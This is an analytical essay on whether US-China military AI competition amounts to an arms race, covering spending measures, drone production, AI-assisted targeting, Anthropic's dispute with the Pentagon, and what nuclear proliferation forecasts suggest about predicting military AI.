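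David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning powerful companies get the government to write rules that suit them. In October he had criticised a draft safety bill written by Anthropic. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that Sacks argued would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies at the true frontier.

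His objection is about who would benefit from the rules, and it does not show that slowing down is impossible. A higher threshold would address part of it. President Trump relied more directly on the race with China. In May he postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

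Some people who want more regulation are also suspicious of Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and says nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Both critics have reason to examine who gains from each rule. Audits and risk assessments would burden small companies more than Anthropic. The waiting period would instead burden leading companies more, because a company with the best model to build with loses the most by waiting.

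## Is military AI competition an arms race now?

Most people debating how to pace AI assume that countries are already racing. Political scientists have usually judged whether past rivals were in an arms race by their military budgets. That test works badly for AI because AI spending is hard to identify in a budget, and AI can change how an army fights at very little cost.

### The spending test

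In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by their military competition and not by domestic politics. The states had to be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defence policies had to depend heavily on each other. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, reports in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 per cent growth, about seven at 10 per cent and about three at 25 per cent.

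Later researchers paid more attention to whether the two build-ups were connected. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) looked for interdependent arming between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993. They listed 71 arms races, and peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry* reproduces the list. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, even when they allowed for the possibility that hostility was causing both the arms races and the conflicts.

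A newer data set, *mmb_war*, follows their approach but drops cases in which the supposed race was actually a war, such as China and Japan from 1940 to 1944. In this data set, 21 per cent of confrontations that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 8 per cent of the others. So it matters whether the United States and China are in an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that arms races are most dangerous between existing rivals, as these two countries are.

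Scharre applied Wallace's test and found that military AI fell well short of an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent.

However, Wallace's test measures growth, and a small share can grow very fast. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31 per cent a year, well above Wallace's threshold. But almost any new technology would pass the test at first, because spending on it starts from nearly nothing. Applying the test to the whole defence budget, on the other hand, could miss rapid growth in AI spending. If AI takes 1 per cent of the budget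 and doubles in a year while everything else stays the same, the total rises by only 1 per cent.

Total budgets are better evidence about the rivalry in general. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for a race. In January 2026 President Trump called for an American military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, about 50 per cent more than the year before. That increase would far exceed the threshold, but it would also pay for ships, missiles and much else that has little to do with AI.

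There is no agreed definition of AI spending either. Bloomberg's figure for the Pentagon's AI spending in 2020 is about six times the Pentagon's own figure for 2021. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request listed $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a little over 1 per cent of the total, but most of that was for uncrewed aircraft, some of which people fly by remote control. The Pentagon asked for much more money for drones in its 2027 request, so the share may be higher now.

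Figures for Chinese spending are less reliable. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated from 2020 purchasing records that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, similar to what the Pentagon was spending. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States three to one. Transformer notes that his company was also pushing for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because China does not publish its military AI budget.

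### Drones and language models in use

Weapons are easier to count than AI spending. Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) and Charles Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) both give production figures for drones. Charles Ferguson is a technology investor and documentary film-maker, not the Hoover Institution's Ferguson, who wants détente with China.

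| Country | Drones | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 4 million a year | Scharre |
| Ukraine | 10 million expected in 2026 | President Zelensky, cited by Charles Ferguson |
| China | 8–15 million expected in 2026, from all manufacturers | Charles Ferguson |
| United States | 50,000 for the army | Scharre |
| United States | 340,000 planned by 2027 | Scharre |

The Chinese figure is a better measure of what China could build in a war than of what its army has. DJI, the dominant company in the market, grew by selling to hobbyists. The American plan comes to about $3,000 a drone, and the United States has missed such targets before. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds.

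Drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to Charles Ferguson's figures. But most of these drones have human pilots, so the figures are better evidence of a drone build-up than of an AI build-up. Many Ukrainian drones can fly the last few hundred metres to a target on their own if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Some long-range drones navigate without GPS by matching what their cameras see to stored satellite pictures. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that drone autonomy is improving but still needs a lot of pilot involvement.

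Weapons that fire without a human decision predate this war. Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried missile defences with an automatic mode for attacks that come too fast for a crew to respond. Navies have rarely used that mode in combat.

Russia and Ukraine come closest to McNamara's idea of action and reaction. Russia jams Ukraine's drones, Ukraine makes them less dependent on a pilot, and manufacturers who talk directly to front-line units can change a product within weeks. But this would not count as an arms race under the rule that removed China and Japan from the list, because Russia and Ukraine are already at war.

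AI has spread faster in headquarters than in weapons. During the 39-day war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American planners used large language models to rank targets and assemble groups of aircraft to strike them. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant battlefield use of such models. They run inside the Maven Smart System, software that displays intelligence from many sources on one screen. The Pentagon has also given three million soldiers and civilian staff access to language models, and over a million have used them. The Carnegie Endowment judges that none of this brought strategic success in Iran or changed how America fights.

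### Three contests that people run together

When politicians talk about "the AI race", they may mean the competition between armed forces to adopt AI, the competition between companies to sell the best models, or the attempt to build AGI. These contests have different participants, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another.

The commercial contest is the easiest to follow because companies release their products. American companies lead, but Scharre writes that Chinese models trail by only a few months. He attributes this partly to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka still put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. This competition is fast, but its main product is a general tool for mostly civilian work, not a weapon.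 CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* also asks how anyone could measure who is ahead.

Lawfare makes a related point about the word "race", which suggests a finish line to most readers. Neither commercial competition nor military adoption has one. A company that releases the best model in March may be second by June. Only a race to build AGI might have a finish line, and only if the first country to succeed could stop the others from catching up.

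A lead in commercial models is therefore poor evidence of a military lead. The United States still struggles to buy cheap drones, even though it has the leading AI companies. Ukraine fights with millions of them without a comparable AI industry.

### A competition in adoption

Scharre thinks the United States and China are in an "adoption competition". Every army will soon have access to roughly the same AI, because companies develop it and their discoveries spread quickly. Armies will differ instead in how well they use it.

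His main historical example is the aircraft carrier. Britain developed carriers first, but it gave control of naval aviation to its air force, and by the Second World War Japan and the United States had overtaken it. He also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. If Biddle is right, the armies in most wars have had similar equipment, and something else decided the outcome.

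*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) also attributes the American gap in military AI to institutions rather than technology. The Carnegie Endowment blames entrenched habits, slow politics and a weakened industrial base, and expects most of these barriers to fall only in a total war with an equal such as China. A country whose bureaucracy is holding back its use of AI is not arming unusually fast, even if its leaders' speeches suggest otherwise.

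Scharre still considers the competition serious. In June 2026 he wanted Washington to restore its ban on selling advanced chips to China, because he thinks computing power will matter as much as factories did in the industrial age. He expected the ban to bring only a small lead in what he called "a constant race". He mainly disputes the idea of a spending race, and describes the rivalry as a security dilemma instead.

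Scharre also worries about an "arms race in speed", which the spending test would miss. If one army lets machines choose targets and can therefore act in seconds, its rival may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines make worse decisions. Neither side ends up with an advantage, and both have less control. Scharre compares this to financial markets, where automated trading has caused sudden crashes that no human could stop in time. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but two armies at war have no equivalent body to pause the fighting.

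An army could enter this kind of race at almost no cost. Once a weapon can find and attack targets by itself, removing the need for human approval may take only a software change, which would not show up in a budget or in satellite images. Low spending is therefore good evidence against a race to buy AI but weak evidence against a race to hand decisions over to it.

Armed forces also hurry for reasons other than rivalry. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the US military carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the skipped tests. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Armed forces might cut corners on AI in the same way even if China and America got along well.

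### The case for a true arms race

Charles Ferguson thinks AI is changing what military power consists of. Humans could not direct hundreds of thousands of drones a day or react in time to an attack by 10,000 of them. Chips are becoming cheap enough to put some intelligence in every weapon, which makes jamming less useful. Uncrewed weapons can also be smaller, cheaper and disposable. He concludes that remaining a superpower will require investment on the scale of the Cold War nuclear complexes, and he sees little hope for arms control because software is easy to hide.

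He may well be right about where warfare is heading, but he spends much of his essay complaining that the United States and Europe are not doing what he thinks they must. He calls America "woefully unprepared" and estimates that its drone plan for 2027 amounts to about a twentieth of Ukrainian production. If so, the United States is not yet racing. His argument is better evidence that an arms race could start than that one has started.

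Charles Ferguson also discloses that he has invested in six AI venture capital funds and owns shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips. He would gain from the spending he recommends, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Scharre and Charles Ferguson disagree about who benefits from military AI. Scharre thinks cheap drones and widely available AI help smaller states, as when Ukraine used drone boats and missiles to sink 13 Russian warships. This implies a competition with many entrants. Charles Ferguson calls the idea that smaller states benefit a dangerous illusion. He expects huge drone forces, run by AI in large data centres, to replace today's improvised ones, much as a few giant companies took over the internet. That implies a competition dominated by America and China. Chatham House (2026) finds that investment in military AI is speeding up worldwide and may let smaller and middle powers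 catch up, which for now fits Scharre's view better.

On the evidence up to late 2026, America and China are in a security dilemma, and some parts of it are growing fast. But we lack good evidence that each is buying military AI because of what the other buys. American drone plans seem to owe at least as much to Ukraine and Iran as to any Chinese purchase. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* warns that two countries can look as if they are racing when they are only modernising at the same time.

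### Is China racing to build AGI?

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive talked publicly about working towards superintelligence. But these companies' ambitions don't amount to a government programme, just as OpenAI's plans were not American policy when it was founded.

The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, aims for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Those targets fit a government that sees AI as a way to raise productivity better than one that expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world.

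Leading Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models. A government that thought these models were about to become decisive weapons would have good reason to stop the releases. But giving models away is a sensible strategy for companies that are behind and want customers, and the Chinese government could stop the releases later.

Rendall and colleagues noted an absence of strict technology controls, but that absence has become a little less clear. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. The controls look more like an attempt to protect an industry than like the secrecy of the Manhattan Project,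 but they show that Beijing now thinks some of its AI is worth guarding.

Charles Ferguson doubts that either government would accept limits on AGI. He could be right even if neither is racing, because a government may refuse to give up an option it has no current plan to use. In 1946 Stalin would not give up the bomb, but he was already running a crash programme to build it. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of a Chinese crash programme for AGI. Most likely, China's companies are pursuing AGI while its government concentrates on AI adoption, though nobody can rule out a secret programme.

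### What governments have said and written down

The United States and China have at least started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

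The United States and China had made more progress on a narrower subject. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

Even if the Shenzhen agreement is exactly what Bessent described, it may not change much. American planners in the Iran war let AI rank the targets and put together the strikes while people remained in charge, which would satisfy a rule that humans must be "involved". Such a rule would also allow one person to approve a hundred machine-generated targets in an hour. A useful rule would have to specify which decisions a person must make and how much time and information that person needs. It would also need a way to verify compliance, since an outside observer can't easily tell whether a human or a program gave the order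 to fire.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for much longer. They have met in Geneva since 2014 under a convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The group works by consensus, so any state that wants to remain free to develop autonomous weapons can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. Russia voted against. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but there is still no treaty.

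Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because the military incentives are too strong. He puts more hope in measures like stock exchange circuit breakers. He has also suggested that rivals could agree on steps to reduce the risk of accidents, which neither side wants.

### A supplier that set conditions

Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead that of AI. A company can therefore object to how an army uses its product, as one company did in 2026.

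Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October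 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse conditions it dislikes, but its refusal may do little to limit the military. The Pentagon was already adding models from several companies to its networks, so it could use another company's model. A single company has much power over military use only if its model is far better than the others or its competitors set the same conditions. If other militaries can copy or download models that are only a few months behind the best, American companies could not keep such models from every military, even by acting together.

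The Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with a desperate race. Anthropic makes some of the strongest models in the world, and a government that thought a lead of a few months would decide the contest with China might have accepted two restrictions to keep using its models. Perhaps officials thought other models were good enough, or cared more about establishing that suppliers don't set the terms. In either case, they were willing to give up some capability for a reason unrelated to China.

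## What can nuclear history predict about military AI?

The rivalry over military AI could still turn into an arms race, and people on all sides of the argument use nuclear history to predict whether it will. But people who lived through that history were bad at predicting it. Even with secret intelligence and well-understood physics, they expected far more countries to build the bomb than ever did.

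### Forecasts of the nuclear club

When a reporter asked President Kennedy in March 1963 whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban, he said he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). People who quote the numbers often leave out the condition. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, and he got a partial one that summer, so his forecast was not simply wrong. He had been less careful as a candidate in 1960, when he claimed that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003).

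A month before the press conference, Robert McNamara had told Kennedy in a secret memorandum that eight more countries might have the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of such forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts. The most extreme came from the British writer Leonard Beaton, who thought in 1966 that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

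| Forecast | What it allowed for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 states by the end of 1964 | 5 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | 8 new states within a decade | 2 (China and Israel) |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 10 states by 1970 | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 or 20 states by 1975 | 7 |
| Beaton, 1966 | 32 states by 1995 | 8 |

These counts include Israel from 1967 and India from its first test in 1974, but exclude the Soviet weapons left in Ukraine and Belarus.

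Kennedy's forecast would have been more accurate if he had assumed that nuclear weapons would keep spreading at the same rate. When he spoke, three countries had followed the United States in 18 years, or one every six years. At that pace there would have been six nuclear states in 1975, one fewer than there were. Over a longer period this method also fails, because it predicts 14 or 15 nuclear states today and there are nine.

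India's test renewed alarm about proliferation. The NSC Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior American officials, feared a "chain reaction" in which perhaps ten more states would acquire nuclear weapons or explosives, particularly if Washington responded quietly. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, a December 1975 CIA essay that was not an official agency position, said further proliferation seemed inevitable and named ten states that could conceivably have nuclear explosives by 1985. By that year South Africa had them, and Pakistan either had them or was close. The other eight never built a bomb, and the list omitted North Korea, which later did.

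### Why the forecasts were wrong

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters confused what a country could do with what it wanted to do. In 1960, for example, the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technical skill to identify 12 countries that could make a few plutonium bombs within five years. Only France, China and India went on to build any. McNamara's memorandum was more useful than its list suggests, because he also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. He rated motivation as high for China and moderate to high for Israel, the two that built it within the decade, and as low or unclear for most of the others.

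Knowing that politics matters is not enough to predict accurately, however. In August 1974, the CIA's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) called political considerations the main factor in how far the bomb would spread. The agencies correctly thought that Israel already had it and that Pakistan would feel one of the strongest urges to follow India. But they gave Argentina an even chance of building a bomb, and the heads of Air Force and Navy intelligence saw a strong chance that Japan would decide it needed one.

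The agencies' mistake about South Africa is the most instructive. They wrote that it would probably go ahead with nuclear weapons if a serious threat emerged among its African neighbours, and that such a threat was highly unlikely in the 1970s. Cuban troops arrived in Angola in large numbers the year after this forecast. The agencies had understood South Africa's motives quite well but failed to foresee a war.

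Some forecasts also failed because governments acted on them. After India's test, nuclear exporters agreed on a list of items that they would sell only under international inspection, and the United States renewed its promises to protect its allies. The agencies had thought that Taiwan was probably heading for a bomb, but that American policy would strongly influence what it did. Washington pressed Taiwan to stop, and finally made it close its programme in 1988. Such a forecast can be reasonable at the time and still turn out wrong.

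Forecasters did get some things right. Every country that built the bomb had been on somebody's list of suspects beforehand, but not every suspect built one. If all the leading suspects had, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009. In 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would become nuclear powers, but not at predicting which borders would change. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think.

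Estimates of arsenals went wrong in much the same way. Around 2000, some analysts thought China could have 3,000 to 5,000 warheads by 2010, but it still had only a few hundred in 2015. Its recent build-up suggests that some of the pessimists were right about the direction but a couple of decades early. A government that had planned around their date would have prepared for a force that did not exist.

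### Seven centuries of weapons

Forecasts of military technology have a better record. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019), Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a study of predictions made in the 1990s about 2020. One prediction was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten experienced military technologists judged the predictions to be 76 per cent true on average. The figure was 87 per cent for information technologies such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 65 per cent for physical ones such as vehicles and armour.

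Kott also looked for a pattern between 1300 and 2015 in weapons that fire directly at a target, such as bows, muskets, anti-tank guns and tanks. His measure was roughly the most kinetic energy a weapon could send at its target in a given time, divided by the weight of the whole system. It doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. That works out to a 450-fold improvement over the first five centuries and a 5,000-fold improvement over the next 185 years.

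Gun designers in 1400 were not trying to follow Kott's curve, so it is some of the best evidence for what Alex Roland called directional force. Individual inventions affect the curve less than one might expect. Each kind of weapon improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a new kind takes over before the overall curve flattens.

But the curve is hard to use for forecasting. Someone who extended the old trend from 1830 would have expected weapons to become about eight times better by 2015, and would have been wrong by a factor of about 600. Kott's formula is also an empirical fit to known weapons, and he acknowledges a fair amount of scatter around it.

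Nuclear weapons offer another warning against extrapolating trends. The record for the largest nuclear explosion rose from about 20 kilotons in 1945 to about 50 megatons in 1961, doubling about every 17 months. If that trend had continued, somebody would have tested a bomb of around 6,000 megatons by 1971. Edward Teller's laboratory had already proposed a bigger one. But the 1961 bomb is still the largest ever exploded, because armed forces had no use for a larger one.

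Kott's results and Yusuf's are compatible because Kott's technologists were mostly predicting what weapons would be able to do, while the nuclear forecasters were predicting what governments would decide. A forecast about military AI usually has to predict both.

### Would the same pressures be stronger?

Competition selects among weapons most strongly when armies use them in war. Military AI is already getting that test, which nuclear arsenals never did. Russia and Ukraine can find out within weeks whether a drone's guidance works under jamming, and other armies can copy what succeeds. This competitive pressure is probably stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, at least for uses that current wars test. It is much weaker for uses such as advising on whether to launch a nuclear attack, where a bad system could stay in service for years before anyone found out.

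Momentum is harder to compare. The Manhattan Project had nothing to sell while it was developing the bomb, so it depended on government money. AI companies can sell each model they develop to lawyers, programmers and students. In Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas lists conditions that helped people hold back from developing technologies in the past: a long and uncertain path with no profit along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. He finds all of them weaker or missing for AI. This makes it hard to imagine a single department ending AI development as a whole, the way one ended Project Pluto.

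But momentum within the armed forces may work against AI, because pilots have careers in existing aircraft and shipyards have contracts for existing ships. In the nuclear case, the laboratories and much of the Air Force both wanted new nuclear weapons. AI can advance quickly in the civilian economy while an army takes ten years to change how it buys drones.

Countries could react to rivals faster in military AI than they did in the nuclear arms race, because software is easy to copy. The Soviet Union still needed a plutonium industry after its spies had described the American bomb, whereas a country that steals a trained AI model needs only the chips to run it. But easy copying also makes a lead less valuable, so a government that expects its rival to catch up within months has less reason to spend heavily to be first.

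Cost, a large part of what Lewis Fry Richardson called fatigue, restrained the nuclear arms race, but it may not restrain every part of an AI race. Data centres are expensive, but letting existing drones fire without human approval costs almost nothing. Commanders who fear hitting their own troops would resist this somewhat. Without their resistance, much less would slow the race to hand decisions to machines than slowed the race to build missiles.

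Misperceptions about military AI could also last longer. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test within days, and satellites later ended the belief in a missile gap. A military AI system gives off no comparable signal when it starts to work, and satellites can't count AI programs. But companies publish test scores for their models and let anyone try them, so governments know far more about each other's basic technology than they did in the 1950s. They are more likely to misjudge what each other's armed forces have done with it.

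Limits are harder to agree on for AI weapons than for nuclear ones, mainly because a trained model can be copied any number of times, which makes it hard to count. Every nuclear warhead needs its own fissile material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so inspectors who can account for the material can limit the number of bombs.

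Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. This could slow a project that needs a huge data centre, but would do little about a small program that steers a drone on a cheap chip. A further problem, Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk, is that people do not yet agree on which AI activities are unsafe, whereas nuclear inspectors know what a safe civilian reactor looks like.

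Robichaud is still fairly hopeful, because nuclear rules also started weak. France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at first, and inspectors could visit only the sites that governments declared. Strengthening the rules took about thirty years and shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Hatz reports a less hopeful view from Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no shared idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like, and they may not have thirty years to find one, since AI models now change every few months.

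### Are scaling laws a self-fulfilling prophecy?

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly and regularly as its developers give it more computing power, data and adjustable parameters. Engineers call such regularities scaling laws. On the 2020 figures, ten times as much computing power reduced the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error would have taken about a million times as much.

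Donald MacKenzie's idea that some technical trends continue because people expect them to seems to fit AI development well. Developers can keep improving their models at the expected rate only if somebody pays for the computing, and investors pay because they expect the next model to be better. Each success makes the next round of funding easier to raise. A company that doubts the trend may feel it has to follow anyway, because its rivals believe in it.

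Belief in the curve affected designs even where the curve was misleading. The 2020 results implied that a developer with more computing power should spend most of it on making the model bigger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a model a quarter of the size of their previous one on more than four times as much text. The smaller model performed better with about the same amount of computing. Partly because of the 2020 results, developers had spent two years building models that were too large for their data.

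But expectations cannot make a model better at predicting text. Researchers found the pattern by training many models, most of them small, and would have found it whether or not investors were excited. The 2022 correction also counts against a purely social explanation, because the experiment contradicted what engineers had expected. By contrast, the supercomputer designers MacKenzie studied built their machines to match a forecast.

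Data and mathematics probably largely determine how much a model improves with a given amount of computing, while money and belief determine how quickly developers add more. If investors lost confidence, progress from larger training runs would slow even if the scaling law still held, though better algorithms could continue to bring improvements at lower cost. The scaling law also can't be used to predict whether a model will tell a tank from a tractor in fog, or whether a general will trust it to do so.

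### A forecast for one weapon

Suppose an analyst wants to know how likely a particular army is to field, within five years, a drone that finds and attacks vehicles without human approval. The analyst breaks the question into four steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
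|---|---|---|
| The technology works well enough | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The army judges it useful | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| A service adopts it | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| No agreement blocks it | 0.8 | 0.30 |

The army has only about a 30 per cent chance of fielding the drone, although the technology will almost certainly work. If the technology were certain to work, that chance would rise to just 34 per cent, but if the chance of adoption rose from 60 to 90 per cent, the chance of fielding the drone would rise to 45 per cent. The analyst should therefore spend more time studying the army than the drone, the opposite of what the National Planning Association did in 1960.

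A war would change the probabilities of the last three steps together. If the army were losing, the analyst might put usefulness at 0.95, adoption at 0.9 and the chance that no agreement blocks the drone at 0.95. The overall probability would then be 73 per cent.

McNamara's list is a rough check on the peacetime figure. He thought all eight countries on it could build a bomb, and two (25 per cent) did so within the decade. A drone is far cheaper and less shocking than a nuclear bomb, so 25 per cent is probably too low for drones. It is still a better starting point than assuming that every army will use whatever works.

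The answer also depends on whether the question is about one army or all of them, since it can be safe to predict that at least one will field the drone even when it would be a poor prediction that every army will. If ten armies each had a 30 per cent chance of fielding it and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 97 per cent. Their decisions would not really be independent, because a treaty could hold all of them back and one army's decision could push others to follow.

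Tetlock and colleagues explain that people also tend to underestimate how a small risk adds up over time. If the 30 per cent chance stayed the same in every five-year period, the army would have a 76 per cent chance of fielding the drone within twenty years. But many countries became less likely to acquire nuclear weapons as they gained allies, signed treaties and got used to living without the bomb.

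Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give too low an estimate, because an army might skip a step. It could buy a drone that needs human approval and remove that requirement during an emergency, without ever formally adopting an autonomous weapon. No country could acquire a nuclear bomb in this unplanned way.

### Predictions that help cause a race

A forecast about a rival can change what both sides do. For example, two governments might each hold back only if they think the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If both put the chance at 70 per cent, neither races. If a respected report then persuades them that it is only 60 per cent, both start racing, and the report appears to have been right.

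The missile gap worked a little like this, since forecasts of a Soviet build-up helped to justify an American one. But experts also spent decades calling the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable, and it mostly didn't happen. The difference may be that forecasts of proliferation went mainly to governments that wanted to prevent it and had ways of doing so. A forecast that China will race to build AI weapons goes to the officials who would run the American side of the race, and they may find it easier to speed up their own work than to stop China's.

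Even a forecast that does not cause a race can limit what people consider doing about one. In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) blames the word "proliferation" for making the spread of the bomb look automatic. The word came from biology, where cells multiply by themselves, and Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961. Experts then remembered the countries that surprised them by building a bomb and forgot the larger number that surprised them by not building one. When inspectors found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, some experts suggested that Saddam Hussein had moved them to Syria or buried them.

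If the spread of nuclear weapons is inevitable, governments can only change its speed. The 1975 CIA essay therefore recommended trying to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". People who are sure that an AI arms race is inevitable may likewise discuss only how to win it. Pelopidas shows how experts can reinforce an assumption that officials already hold, but does not show that experts' predictions cause countries to arm.

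A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. Kennedy included an "unless" in his forecast and used the forecast to argue for a treaty. A forecast of an AI race is more useful if the forecaster names the decisions that would make it wrong.

### Learning from a single case

The nuclear arms race happened once, so nobody can tell how much of the outcome was luck. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk of such use had been one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would have been 92 per cent. If the risk had been one in a hundred, the chance would still have been 44 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one, and the world's survival of the nuclear arms race is very little evidence that it will survive an AI one.

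Researchers who study the spread of nuclear weapons, rather than the superpowers' race, have several dozen countries to compare. But Montgomery and Sagan (2009) warn in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are often unclear. Researchers rarely check whether different dates would change their results, and they tend to leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, which are hard to measure.

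Other technologies would supply more cases, but people disagree about which ones resemble AI. Maas calls this "reference class tennis" on his blog criticalmaas, with one player comparing AI to electricity and another comparing it to nuclear weapons. There may be no single right comparison, because military AI is several different things. A project to build superintelligence in a few giant data centres resembles the Manhattan Project in many ways, while a cheap drone that attacks whatever matches its target description is more like a landmine, which also kills without a human decision at the moment of attack.

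The history of landmines is less encouraging than that of nuclear proliferation, but better than a determinist would expect. More than 160 countries joined a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although mines are cheap, useful and easy to make. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, five members that border Russia announced they were leaving.
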